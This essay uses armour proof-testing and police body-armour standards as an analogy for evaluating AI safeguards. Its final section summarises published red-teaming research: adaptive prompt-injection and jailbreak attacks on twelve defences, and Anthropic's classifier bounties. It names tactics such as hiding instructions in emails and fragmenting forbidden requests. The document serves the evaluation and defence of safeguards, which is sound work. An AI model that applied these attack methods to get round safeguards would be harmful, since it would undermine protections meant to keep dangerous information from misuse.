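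The margin is much smaller with pistols. The pistol ball that hit the Augsburg plate had nine to eleven times the energy of an arrow, which leaves little or no margin. The real margin was probably larger, because a pistol ball is smaller than the bullet Williams used and needs less energy to make a hole. Still, I would trust a musket dent more than a pistol dent as evidence that armour would stop arrows, and a buyer often could not tell which gun had made the dent.

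### Marks that named the weapon

European armourers partly solved this by recording what a piece had withstood. In 1448 the statutes of the armourers of Angers, in western France, set two grades of proof. Armour received two marks if it could stop a bolt from a heavy crossbow bent with a windlass, and one mark if it could stop arrows and bolts from a smaller crossbow bent with a hook on the soldier's belt. The grades ranked the weapons by strength, so anyone who saw two marks could assume that the armour would also stop the weaker ones.

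A crossbow is also a more repeatable test than a gun. The stiffness of the bow and the length of the draw largely determine its force, so naming the weapon nearly specifies the proof load. Buyers could even get special ammunition for testing. City accounts from Angers in 1378 list iron bolt heads for proof separately from common ones, and in 1419 proof arrows cost twice as much as ordinary ones.

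The French scholar Charles Buttin thought in 1901 that the number of marks on armour indicated its strength more generally. Williams checked this on 72 marked pieces from northern Italy and found no connection between the number of marks and the quality of the metal. About 60% of the pieces with two marks had been heat-treated, much the same as in the whole group. Marked pieces were more likely to be hardened than unmarked ones, since makers had hardened 45 of the 72 marked pieces but only 12 of 44 unmarked ones. These results do not refute the Angers statute, which was a rule for one French town. A piece with two marks could also have been thicker, which a study of the metal alone would not show. But the results do mean that a buyer had to know the local rules to interpret the marks.

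When guns became the main threat, customers began asking for protection against particular guns. A 1569 order at Nantes was for 612 cuirasses with fronts that could stop arquebus shot and backs that could stop pistol shot. More than a century later, the French writer Gaya still recommended musket proof for the helmet and the front of the cuirass, and pistol or carbine proof for the rest. The lower standard for the rest saved weight, which mattered a great deal. A very thick armour in Paris that belonged to the Duke of Guise weighs 42 kilograms, about twice as much as a Japanese set, and has three bullet marks on the breastplate.

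Some testers fired more than once. According to a Roman armoury record of 1627, some old armour had taken two or three hits from the weapon it was supposed to resist. Repeated hits guard against a lucky result from a weak charge or a glancing ball, but not against using too little powder every time.

The powder was still the weak point. *The Arms and Armour at Armourers' Hall* (Dillon, 1911) mentions a man in the Verney family papers who tested armour with as much powder as would cover the bullet in his open hand. This was a sensible rule of thumb because a bigger ball got more powder. But the amount also depended on the shape of the hand and on what the tester counted as covered, and half a teaspoon more or less was enough to change the test completely. The story does not give the distance either.

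Richard Hals was choosing a suit of armour for his cousin in London in 1667. The cousin wanted a second test, but the armourer refused because he had already finished the suit. Dillon thinks that makers generally ran the tests themselves and would not repeat them on polished armour. This was reasonable, since a shot would damage the finish, just as it would damage new lacquer on Japanese armour. But the customer still had to take the seller's word that the armour would stop a bullet, because he could not tell by looking at it.

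Finishing could also remove some of the evidence. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Cuirassier's Armor* reports that the maker of a Dutch armour of 1621 hammered out the dents in the breastplate and backplate until only slight hollows remained, then worked these into the decoration. On a suit made in Brescia for Louis XIV, the engraver turned the bullet mark into the centre of a rose. Both treatments left proof of a shot, but after the hammering nobody could learn anything from the depth of the dent.

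### The trial of 1590

Accounts of tests are rare. One of the best is in a letter of 12 October 1590 from Sir Henry Lee, who ran Elizabeth I's armoury, to her chief minister, Lord Burghley. English armourers used imported metal, and a gentleman from Shropshire wanted them to use iron from his county. He sent Lee a new breastplate that he believed was light and strong. Lee had the royal workshop at Greenwich make another of exactly the same weight from "metal of Hungary", a loose name for iron from the German-speaking lands.

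Lee's men then shot at both with equal charges. The Greenwich plate had little more than a dent. The ball went through the Shropshire plate and tore the wooden beam behind it for about a finger's length. "Thus much for the English metal", Lee concluded, and he advised Burghley to stay with foreign metal.

The two plates in the test weighed the same, so neither side could win by using more iron. The charges were also equal, so the result shows that one plate withstood a load that the other did not, even if nobody knows how much powder was used. Without that figure, the test can't guarantee what the plate will stop, but the missing figure weakens the comparison much less.

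But the plates differed in more than their metal. The Greenwich workshop employed some of the finest armourers in Europe, who knew how to shape and harden a breastplate. Nobody recorded who made the Shropshire one, and it may have been a country smith. He could have ruined good iron, or spread the same weight over a larger plate and left it thinner in the middle. Luck could also have affected the result, since each plate was shot only once and the two balls may have struck at different angles or hit metal of different thickness.

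In Dillon's retelling, Lee ordered both breastplates himself, which might have removed the difference in workmanship. But the letter, which Dillon had published more than twenty years earlier, describes the Shropshire plate as "sent out of the country", so the retelling is probably a simplification. Dillon also points out that nobody knows the range.

The people in charge were not neutral either. The Greenwich armourers had made the plate that was tested against the rival metal. One of the two official witnesses was Lee's cousin and deputy. In the same year, the London armourers' company paid Lee £50 for stopping a man named Stanley from setting up as an armourer, and Lee used the letter about the trial to plead for the company. None of this shows that he cheated, since a skilled workshop could easily have beaten a provincial one in an honest test.

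The trial worked well enough as a proof test, since it showed that one breastplate could stop a certain pistol shot and another could not. But Lee treated it as a type test of English iron, when he had only one English breastplate and different armourers had made it. He could have learned much more by sending bars of Shropshire iron to Greenwich, having the same armourers make several plates from each metal, and shooting at all of them.

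## What the shot left out, and how modern armour standards respond

In 1590 Sir Henry Lee judged all English iron by one breastplate. The owner of a tested suit could make the same mistake by taking the dent on his chest as proof that all his armour would stop any shot he might face.

### The parts nobody shot

European armourers made breastplates thick in the middle and thinner towards the sides. In *Thickness Mapping of Body Armour*, Lazar and Kraner (2019) measured eight breastplates in the National Museum of Slovenia, dating from the early sixteenth century to the mid-nineteenth. Excluding the reinforced rims, the heaviest is 7.8 millimetres at its thickest point and 1.5 at its thinnest. Another ranges from 3.2 to 0.4 millimetres. Lazar and Kraner argue that armourers knew no wearable suit could stop everything, so they concentrated the metal over the most vital areas.

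This was good design, but a ball that could not pierce the middle of such a plate might easily have gone through the side. At its weakest point, the heavy breastplate is thinner than the wrought-iron plate that Williams found a 900-joule bullet could pierce. A musket ball at the average Graz speed carried about three times that energy.

Ffoulkes (1912), in *The Armourer and His Craft from the XIth to the XVIth Century*, mentions a half-suit that once belonged to New College, Oxford. A bullet had dented the extra plate over its chest and the cuirass underneath, but bullets had gone through the backplate and the helmet. He does not say whether a tester or an enemy fired the shots. Either way, someone who examined only the front would have thought the armour bulletproof.

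Some customers seem to have learned to name each piece that had to be proof. A French order of 1568 specifies pistol proof separately for the cuirass, the helmet, the arm guards and the short thigh guards. Ffoulkes suspects that an armourer had previously described a whole suit as proof when only the cuirass was. He also thinks that makers often tested one piece and made the others from similar material.

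Armour needs an opening at the armpit so the arm can move, and no test could fix that. Armourers could only narrow the opening with small separate plates. It mattered fairly little against guns, since most of the long guns at Graz could hit a man at 100 metres only by luck. If weak spots make up a tenth of the target, a ball that strikes at random will hit one about one time in ten. A man with a dagger can aim for the armpit every time, so keeping the opening small protects the wearer much less. People who attack chatbots can likewise aim for the weak spots in the safeguards.

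### A second ball, and a plate that holds

The first ball stretches and thins the iron where it lands, so a second one in the same place might go through. Suppose the target is 35 centimetres square and the second ball is dangerous only if it lands within 3 centimetres of the first. That zone covers about 28 of the target's 1,225 square centimetres, so a random second hit has about a 2% chance of landing there. Armourers could reasonably ignore this risk, at least for guns that nobody could aim well.

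A plate that stopped the bullet could also injure the wearer, because the iron dents inwards. The smith in Samurai Museum Berlin's account allowed for this by passing a cuirass only if the dent was small. But the museum gives no figure for "small", and each smith could set his own limit.

Modern soft vests have the same problem, but worse, because fabric gives way more than iron. In 1975 a robber in Seattle shot a police officer, Raymond Johnson, twice in the chest with a .38 pistol. Johnson was wearing one of 5,000 vests that the US government was testing, made of a new fibre called Kevlar, and neither bullet got through. According to *Body Armor Safety Initiative* (Tompkins, 2006), he had bruises on his chest and severe injuries to his hand, which the vest did not cover.

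### Matsumoto's sign

According to the sign at Matsumoto Castle, even heavy armour could not stop a musket ball from close range. This seems to contradict every test dent in a Japanese cuirass. The Japanese version, also from MLIT, leaves out the words about close range and says that heavy armour could not stop matchlock balls at all. That universal claim is false if even one test dent is genuine.

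The English version is easier to defend, but distance alone explains little. On the Graz figures, a ball loses only about a tenth of its energy in the first ten metres, so a plate that stopped a ball at that distance withstood about nine-tenths of its muzzle energy. The same plate would fail against the same gun at point-blank range only if its limit lay within the remaining tenth. This could happen, but not often enough to explain the disagreement.

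More probably, the sign and the dents concern different armour and different shots. The sign describes samurai armour in general, while a cuirass with a test mark was worth more because most did not have one. The smith may also have used less powder than an enemy would. The sign can then be right about what most samurai could expect in battle, even if a certificate is right about one plate and one shot. But however the sign is read, it contradicts an owner's belief that a tested cuirass would stop any matchlock at any distance.

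Armour that failed against a well-loaded gun could still be worth wearing. Ffoulkes quotes a French military handbook of 1537, which admits that armour was too weak for gunfire but says an arquebus was sometimes so badly loaded, or fired from so far away, that even modest armour saved a life. Two centuries later Marshal Saxe, a French commander, still recommended armour for cavalry because he thought swords, lances and spent bullets caused a large share of wounds.

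Guns also improved after armourers had finished their tests. Ffoulkes infers from the records that muskets became more effective in the early seventeenth century and that proof armour became heavier in response. Later records mention pistol proof more often, and he concludes that soldiers would rather risk a musket ball than carry the extra weight. A breastplate that passed an honest musket test in 1590 might not have stopped a ball from a musket made thirty years later.

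### Who loaded the gun

The London armourer who refused a second test in 1667 said that workmen did not customarily test finished armour. The suit cost £14 2s. 8d. and did not fit when it arrived. Richard Hals was buying it for his cousin, and Ffoulkes's account reads as though Hals had carried out the first test himself. That would have been better evidence than the seller's word, but the cousin, who would wear the armour, had not seen the test.

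The maker probably chose the powder charge in most cases, and he had a reason to choose a light one. Colombo of Brescia used too much powder and ruined a breastplate he could otherwise have sold. An armourer who used too little lost nothing, because the customer could not work out the charge from the dent. A harder test would have been worth more to the buyer, but he could not tell when to pay more for one.

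Even a tester who wasn't selling the piece could have an interest in the result. Ffoulkes identifies the master workman at Greenwich, whose shop made the winning breastplate in 1590, as Jacob Topf from Innsbruck. He argues that Topf must have had friends among the iron merchants there, so would have wanted the foreign metal to win, but he names none of them, so this is a guess.

Medieval towns had partly dealt with this problem by involving people other than the seller. Under London regulations of 1347, nobody could sell a helmet until the wardens of the trade had examined and marked it. The wardens were also helmet makers, but they were not selling the helmet they examined. In 1470 the city of Tours paid a goldsmith for six steel punches to mark armour made there, in a form the king had ordered, and for repairing two that had split in use. Neither record describes the test behind the mark,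 so buyers of officially stamped armour still had to guess about the powder used in any test.

### Fixed bullets and chosen targets

Police forces in the United States can buy armour that independent, accredited laboratories have tested. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, published its first standard for police vests in 1972, and the current version is *Ballistic Resistance of Body Armor* (2023). The laboratories shoot samples of each model, and the agency lists the models that pass. About 37% of submitted models fail, but nobody knows the comparable figure for Japanese armour.

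This is a type test, so nobody has shot the vest that a particular officer wears. The agency also inspects and tests certified models later, which helps catch manufacturers whose production quality has dropped. Following the standard is voluntary.

The standard specifies the bullet and its speed instead of relying on the smith's handful of powder. Under the previous version, from 2008, one grade of new vest had to stop an 8-gram, 9-millimetre bullet at 373 metres per second, give or take 9.1, according to Adept's *Armor Levels*. That tolerance lets the bullet's energy vary by about 5% either way. With the matchlock replica at the Royal Armouries, changing the charge by half a teaspoon of powder had changed the energy by almost half.

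Even when a standard specifies the bullet, its manufacturer can change it. Remington recently raised the zinc content of the metal jacket on a 9-millimetre test bullet from about 11% to 31%. *Implementation of NIJ Standard 0101.07*, by Greene, Gardner and colleagues, describes how five laboratories fired more than 1,100 shots to compare the old and new versions. The two performed equally well against one woven fabric, but the new bullet had to travel 2.6% faster to penetrate a polyethylene panel in half of the shots. The difference is small, but a vest that narrowly failed with the old bullet could pass with the new one.

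Laboratories also fire several shots at each panel, aiming at places where it is likely to fail. Another government agency mounted vests on a gelatin model of a woman's torso and fired at the top edge from a steep angle. Some bullets glanced off a layer in the middle of the vest and went into the neck. The 2023 standard therefore added a 45-degree shot near the neck.

Defining a failure for the neck shot then took several attempts, because a bullet that slides out of the edge of the vest has neither gone through it nor stopped in it. The National Institute of Justice's *NIJ Standard 0101.07, Ballistic Resistance of Body Armor Addendum 2* (2025), issued in July, instructed laboratories to put a sheet of cardboard beside the vest to catch such bullets. *NIJ Standard 0101.07, Ballistic Resistance of Body Armor Addendum 3* (2025), issued in November, simplified the rule so that a panel fails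 if it does not retain every part of the bullet.

Before some tests, laboratories tumble soft panels in a machine to imitate wear, which can crease them. Greene and colleagues report that testers must now aim at these creases where the spacing rules allow. This is much closer to red-teaming than the Japanese test was, because the tester looks for the place where the armour will fail.

The standard also covers injury from bullets that the vest stops. The laboratory straps the panel to a block of clay and measures the dent each shot leaves in the clay. In the tests of the early 2000s, the limit was 44 millimetres. Tompkins explains that a deeper dent means the wearer may be seriously injured.

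Japan's defence standard NDS Z 0012B (2019), which covers armour in general, tests for flying fragments instead. The tester places a 0.5 mm aluminium sheet 15 cm behind the armour. The armour fails if light shows through the sheet after the shot, even if the bullet stopped and only a splinter of the armour pierced the sheet. A smith who checked a cuirass for holes could have missed such a splinter.

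Neither standard tests two shots in the same place. The Japanese standard requires at least two bullet-core diameters between hits, measured from the outer edge of any crack or bulge. It recommends testing ceramic armour at the seams and corners where tiles meet, since the result can depend on where the bullet lands.

The American certificate is also limited to the torso. The addendum of July 2025 excludes protection for the limbs and groin, and for dogs and horses. Knives have a separate standard. A stabbing or a shot to the legs can therefore injure an officer even if the armour performs exactly as certified.

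### The speed that gets through half the time

A pass at one speed does not show how close the armour came to failing, so testers also look for V50, the speed at which a bullet has a 50% chance of getting through. In the NDS Z 0012B method, the tester first fires at a speed near the expected limit. If the armour stops the bullet, the next shot is 30 metres per second faster, and if the bullet gets through, the next shot is 30 slower. Whenever the result changes, the tester adjusts the speed in the opposite direction by only 15. The series ends when three stops and three penetrations fall within 46 metres per second of one another, and V50 is the average of those six speeds.

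An invented series might look like this:

| Shot | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 m/s | stopped |
| 2 | 480 m/s | stopped |
| 3 | 510 m/s | went through |
| 4 | 495 m/s | went through |
| 5 | 465 m/s | stopped |
| 6 | 480 m/s | went through |
| 7 | 465 m/s | stopped |

The last six shots meet the rule, and their average speed is 482.5 metres per second. At 480, the armour stopped one bullet and let another through. Real armour has no sharp limit, because at speeds near the limit, small differences in the bullet and the material decide the result. The argument that armour which stops one shot will stop all weaker ones is therefore safe only if the test shot was comfortably stronger than the shots the wearer will face.

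A slower bullet can even penetrate some armour that stops a faster one. Ceramic armour works largely by breaking the bullet's hard core. Below a certain speed the core may stay whole and go through, a problem known in the Japanese standard as the shatter gap. Such armour has more than one V50, and threats to it can't be ranked simply by speed. Under the standard, testers should therefore consider lower speeds too.

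V50 is useful for comparing materials, but a vest that stops only half of shots doesn't protect its wearer well enough. Greene and colleagues report that the American standard is stricter, requiring an estimated chance of penetration below 5% at the specified speed.

The Japanese standard has a table showing how many bullets in a row the armour must stop before the tester can trust it. If the chance of stopping each one is *p*, the chance of stopping *n* in a row is *pⁿ*. To be 95% confident that *p* is at least 95%, the tester needs 0.95ⁿ to fall below 0.05, which takes 59 shots without a failure. If one shot gets through, the number rises to 93. A single stop supports only 50% confidence that the armour would stop at least half of such shots.

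The six dents in the seventeenth-century cuirass are slightly stronger evidence. By the same table, six stops give 95% confidence that it would stop at least 60% of similar shots. That figure is too low if the smith used a heavy charge, because the formula uses only the number of stops. But he could not have reached 59 stops without destroying the cuirass. Strong statistical evidence has to come from testing many samples of one design, and it applies to the vest in use only as far as the samples resemble it.

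### Vests that weakened

On 23 June 2003, Edward Limbacher, a police officer in Forest Hills, Pennsylvania, was trying to arrest a drug suspect when the suspect shot him in the arm and abdomen with a .40 calibre pistol. Limbacher was wearing a fairly new vest made mostly of Zylon, a very strong Japanese fibre, but the bullet went through it and injured him badly. He survived. It was the first case reported to the National Institute of Justice in which a vest that met the institute's standard had failed to stop a bullet it was meant to stop.

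Tompkins reports that the bullet was broadly similar to those in the certification tests and no faster, though it differed somewhat in shape and in how it deformed. Prosecutors needed the front of the vest as evidence, so investigators examined the back panel. Its yarn was up to 30% weaker than yarn from new vests.

They then tried to reproduce the failure. They took 32 panels of the same type and kept half in a warm, humid chamber for five months, until the yarn was as weak as the officer's. They shot each panel six times, varying the angle and other conditions they suspected, and none of the 192 bullets got through.

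Meanwhile, the National Institute of Justice collected used Zylon vests from police forces across the country. According to its *Third Status Report to the Attorney General on Body Armor Safety Initiative* (2005), laboratories fired six shots at a panel from each of 103 vests, and at least one bullet went through 60 of them. Another 39 stopped every bullet but left too deep a hollow in the clay behind the panel. Only four vests met all the requirements for new armour.

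The 58% penetration rate is a poor estimate for all Zylon vests because the sample was not random. Police forces picked out the first 28 vests as worst cases, and the agency obtained only 75 of the nearly 500 it wanted for the second round, partly because manufacturers were already buying vests back. The rate is still far too high for the problem to have been one bad vest, especially since the second round, which did not select for worst cases, had a higher rate (64%) than the first. Part of that difference may be because the laboratories tested only the second group wet, as the standard required.

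An officer could not have told by age or appearance which vests would fail. In the second round, bullets went through 66% of the vests less than five years old and 67% of those slightly older. They also went through six of the ten vests with only light or moderate wear. The groups are too small to rule out a connection with wear, but they do show that a bullet could go through a vest in good condition.

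The cause seems to have been chemical. Moisture and light break a ring in the Zylon molecule, which weakens the fibre. New yarn sealed in dry argon at 55°C for seven months did not weaken significantly, so heat alone was not the cause. Many vests had covers that kept out liquid water but let vapour through, and some had breathable covers that made it easier for vapour to pass. In a technical bulletin revised in 2001, two years before the shooting, Zylon's manufacturer, Toyobo, had reported that heat, humidity and light weakened the fibre.

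The 192 failed attempts to pierce the laboratory panels are harder to explain. By the Japanese formula, 96 straight stops on the artificially aged panels would give 95% confidence that such panels stop about 97% of bullets, yet used vests failed in large numbers. Some of the difference may arise because the used vests were of many models and the laboratory panels of only one. But a warm, damp chamber also doesn't reproduce sunlight or years of bending at the waist, and yarn strength may not fully measure the damage. Tompkins writes that the agency still could not say definitely why Limbacher's vest had failed.

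### What changed after Zylon

More than 240,000 Zylon vests may have been in use in 2003, and over 260 models met the American standard. Second Chance, which made Limbacher's vest, offered customers an extra panel to insert. The panel improved the vests, but not to the standard required of new ones. In June 2005 the company recommended replacing its vests immediately, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Body Armor Safety Initiative News 2005* (2005).

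The National Institute of Justice accepted that its test had measured only new armour. In August 2005 it stopped recognising vests containing Zylon unless the manufacturer could show that they would keep their strength throughout the warranty period. Officers were to keep wearing their old vests until they had replacements, since a weakened vest was better than none. The Department of Justice provided $33.6 million towards new vests.

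For other materials, a manufacturer could send in evidence that the vest would last, or have a company officer sign a statement that he reasonably believed it would and had objective evidence for this. The agency could demand to see that evidence, and it planned spot checks. This still brought back some of the old trouble with armourers' tests, because the seller was again vouching for the part that the buyer could not see. The agency had little choice, because there was not yet an accepted method for testing how vests would hold up over years of police work.

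The 2008 standard replaced this stopgap and, as Police Magazine describes, required much more exposure to humidity and simulated wear before the shooting. But the worn samples were shot with slower bullets. For the 9-millimetre grade, the speed was 355 metres per second instead of 373, which is about 9% less energy. Under the 2023 standard, worn samples have to stop bullets at full speed. Vests certified under the older rules will stay in use for years, and the National Institute of Justice expects to keep them on its list until at least the end of 2029.

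## What happens when AI safeguards are attacked in earnest

A laboratory that tests a police vest fires the bullets listed in the standard. Developers often test AI safeguards similarly, using a fixed list of known attacks called a static test set. The test is easy to run and subjects every safeguard to the same attacks. But these attacks are known because they worked on some earlier model, and anyone who builds a new safeguard can study them first or even train the safeguard on them.

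An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against a particular safeguard. The attacker tries something, sees how the system responds and adjusts the next attempt. The laboratories that aim at creases in worn vests do a little of this, but they still have to fire the listed bullets.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. Their attack success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported rates near zero.

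Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a calendar entry, that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

The team used four families of attack. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to find changes of wording that would help the attack. Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks and rewards it for the ones that get further. Search methods keep a pool of attacks, have a language model rewrite the promising ones and score the results. In the fourth family, people write the attacks. All four involve proposing attacks, scoring them, keeping the best and revising those. For each defence, the team chose the methods that seemed most likely to work.

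Two of the defences only change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks with ready-made attacks. Those attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the team's search method succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

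The full results vary more by model than that summary suggests. Each cell of this table gives the success rate of the ready-made attack, followed by that of the search method.

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
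| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |

The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injected instructions. GPT-5 Mini's result is more worrying. With no added defence, it failed 0% of the time on the static test but 75% of the time against an attacker who adapted. A developer who added a useless defence to GPT-5 Mini and ran only the static test could have reported that the defence stopped every attack.

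Nasr and colleagues conclude that these two defences made models no more robust. That seems too harsh for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47% on a sample of 80 tasks. They believe more queries would have broken Spotlighting on this model as well. That is plausible, because they stopped each search after 800 queries, but they did not test it.

Other kinds of defence did little better. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against known attacks, failed on every request in the team's test. Three of the four filters, which are separate models that detect attacks, let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

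Knowing the defence's design helped the attacker. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and checks whether it takes the same suspicious actions. The search method beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of the defence and 95% of the time when the team supplied a full one.

These figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on the benchmark its developers had used. They warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable. Circuit Breakers' 100% is for harmful requests and MELON's 95% is for office tasks, so the five-point difference does not show which defence is better.

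The results also apply less to the largest commercial chatbots than to published research. Most of the filters were small models, and the search method had access to each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a company would not normally show to a user. The experiment does establish that a low score on a static test is very poor evidence of resistance to someone who keeps trying.

### Five hundred people and a prize

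For the human attacks, the team ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and between them they beat all 40 challenges. They could watch the model's reasoning and actions as it worked, but they did not know whether a defence was in place.

People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try while the program had only one run at each scenario. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program.

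Most individual attempts failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2 to 0.3% of submissions worked, but somebody got through all the same.

The success rate per attempt can also make a defence look worse than it is. When the contest put a filter called PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without the filter. The filter only blocks things, so it can hardly have made the model easier to attack. More probably, different people attacked the two versions, or the same people had learned something in between. When a smith fired at his own cuirass, he knew that the same man had loaded the gun each time.

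### Anthropic's first bounty

The strongest published evidence in favour of safeguards comes from Anthropic, which has paid outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers. According to Sharma and colleagues, the company selected 405 of 800 applicants for the first bounty. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic explained the system's architecture to participants and offered up to $15,000 for a report.

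To win the full amount, an attacker needed a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. A language model graded the answers. For most of the programme, attackers could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

Over two months they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400) and sent in 113 reports. Nobody answered all ten questions. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at half detail, but when the team required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

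This was a good result against attackers who stood to gain money and knew how the system was built. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic had set it up to be as robust as possible and could not have sold it in that state.

The choice of questions also affected the results. Only four reports included an answer to the hardest question, while more than thirty included one to the easiest. A developer could make a safeguard look stronger by picking questions it guards unusually well, much as a smith could make armour look stronger by using less powder. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions a real attacker would need answered.

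They also found that the most successful attackers had mostly exploited the way answers were marked. Some got the model to write very long answers, which earned marks by touching on many topics. Others reworded the questions to sound harmless, which often made the answers less useful. The nine best reports therefore probably make the classifiers look weaker than they were.

One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. The team found that a programming error had let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had detected harmful content. Sharma and colleagues correctly did not count this as a failure of the classifier, but an attacker would still have had the answer.

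Willison, a programmer and widely read blogger, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because he thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap. Anthropic does report such partial successes in the paper, but most readers will remember "no universal jailbreak". That result is much less reassuring about a trained chemist who is stuck on one step than about a novice.

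The team later replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against several versions of the model. A version with no safety training gave a harmful answer only about 16% of the time, because the attackers had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Refusal training therefore stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, though someone who saw only the 14% might think it had stopped 86% of all the attacks.

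### A week open to the public

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and let anyone try to get past its safeguards on eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 attackers, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. The number of people who passed the first question was also 339, so the count may leave out everyone who failed it.

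Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another came close. The other two got answers to all eight questions, but their methods were not general enough to meet the contest rules. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, so for part of the time that the system held, nobody had a financial reason to break it. But the attackers had advantages that a criminal would lack. They learned at once from an automatic marker whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week to give the attackers a fixed target. In ordinary use, it could have watched for accounts that kept setting off the classifiers and blocked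 the attack methods they found.

The two contests involved roughly similar amounts of effort but ended differently. The public version was probably less strict than the prototype, since Anthropic had by then developed a version that refused far less ordinary traffic. The instant marking may have mattered as much. The questions and the people also changed, so nobody can tell from the results which change let the attackers through.

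### Four versions of the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues later ran more bounties on four successive designs. They record a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
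| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Attackers beat the oldest design mainly by scattering a forbidden request through harmless text for the model to piece together, or by getting the model to disguise its answer. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got the model to answer all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find. The four attacks that did so against the older design took an average of 27 hours to find.

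An attack that gets through may still do limited damage. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises of this kind on a model that normally scored 74% on a hard science test. Its score fell to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Similarly, the pistol ball at Graz pierced the breastplate but stopped in the linen. Defenders can't count on this, though, because the two disguises impaired the model's reasoning by such different amounts that another probably exists that would impair it less.

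The final system held up best, with attackers finding one vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours. It also refused few enough harmless requests to be usable, unlike the prototype in the first bounty.

But one vulnerability is too few to show that this system was stronger than the others. If it had been as weak as the two-stage system, attackers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. Even if it had been as weak as the oldest design, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation wrongly assumes that attempts were independent and equally skilled. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between bounties.

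The zero for the two-stage system calls for caution beyond the statistical warning. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's paid attackers had missed these in 569,000 attempts. The zero for the final system comes from the same kind of bounty, so attackers may also have missed jailbreaks there.

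Total hours can therefore overstate how thorough an attack was. In the first bounty, active participants averaged about 26 hours each. The one serious attack on the final system took 30 hours to find. A hundred people who each give up after ten hours add a thousand hours to the total, but none of them gets as far as one person who works for thirty.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its own experts take to break a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The institute uses this term for a method that reliably extracts forbidden information, about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would give it.

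In one test of safeguards against biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to get past them by finding and using a publicly known weakness. Six months later, getting past another system's safeguards took more than 7 hours and required a new method. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

That is a fortyfold improvement, but between only two systems, both unnamed. The institute found that other systems released at about the same time still failed against basic attacks that anyone could look up. Biological misuse is also the area where companies have worked hardest. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's staff, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking the safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were about 15 times easier to break.

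More capable models were not much harder to attack. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. The institute thinks the amount of work a company puts into its defences matters most. This is encouraging, since companies can choose to do that work, but it also means a buyer can't assume the newest model is the best protected.

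Expert time is useful for much the same reason as V50, the speed at which half the bullets get through a vest. It gives some idea of how much effort a safeguard withstood, even if the safeguard eventually failed. One bullet piercing a vest doesn't make it easier for the next to get through, but once an expert has spent seven hours finding a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it in minutes. The jailbreak then keeps working until the developer notices and blocks it.

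How long an attack takes also depends on what the company lets the experts see. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The institute could also have individual protections switched off to test the others. An outsider with none of this would probably need longer. But an outsider could spend months on the attack, while the institute's staff have other systems to test.

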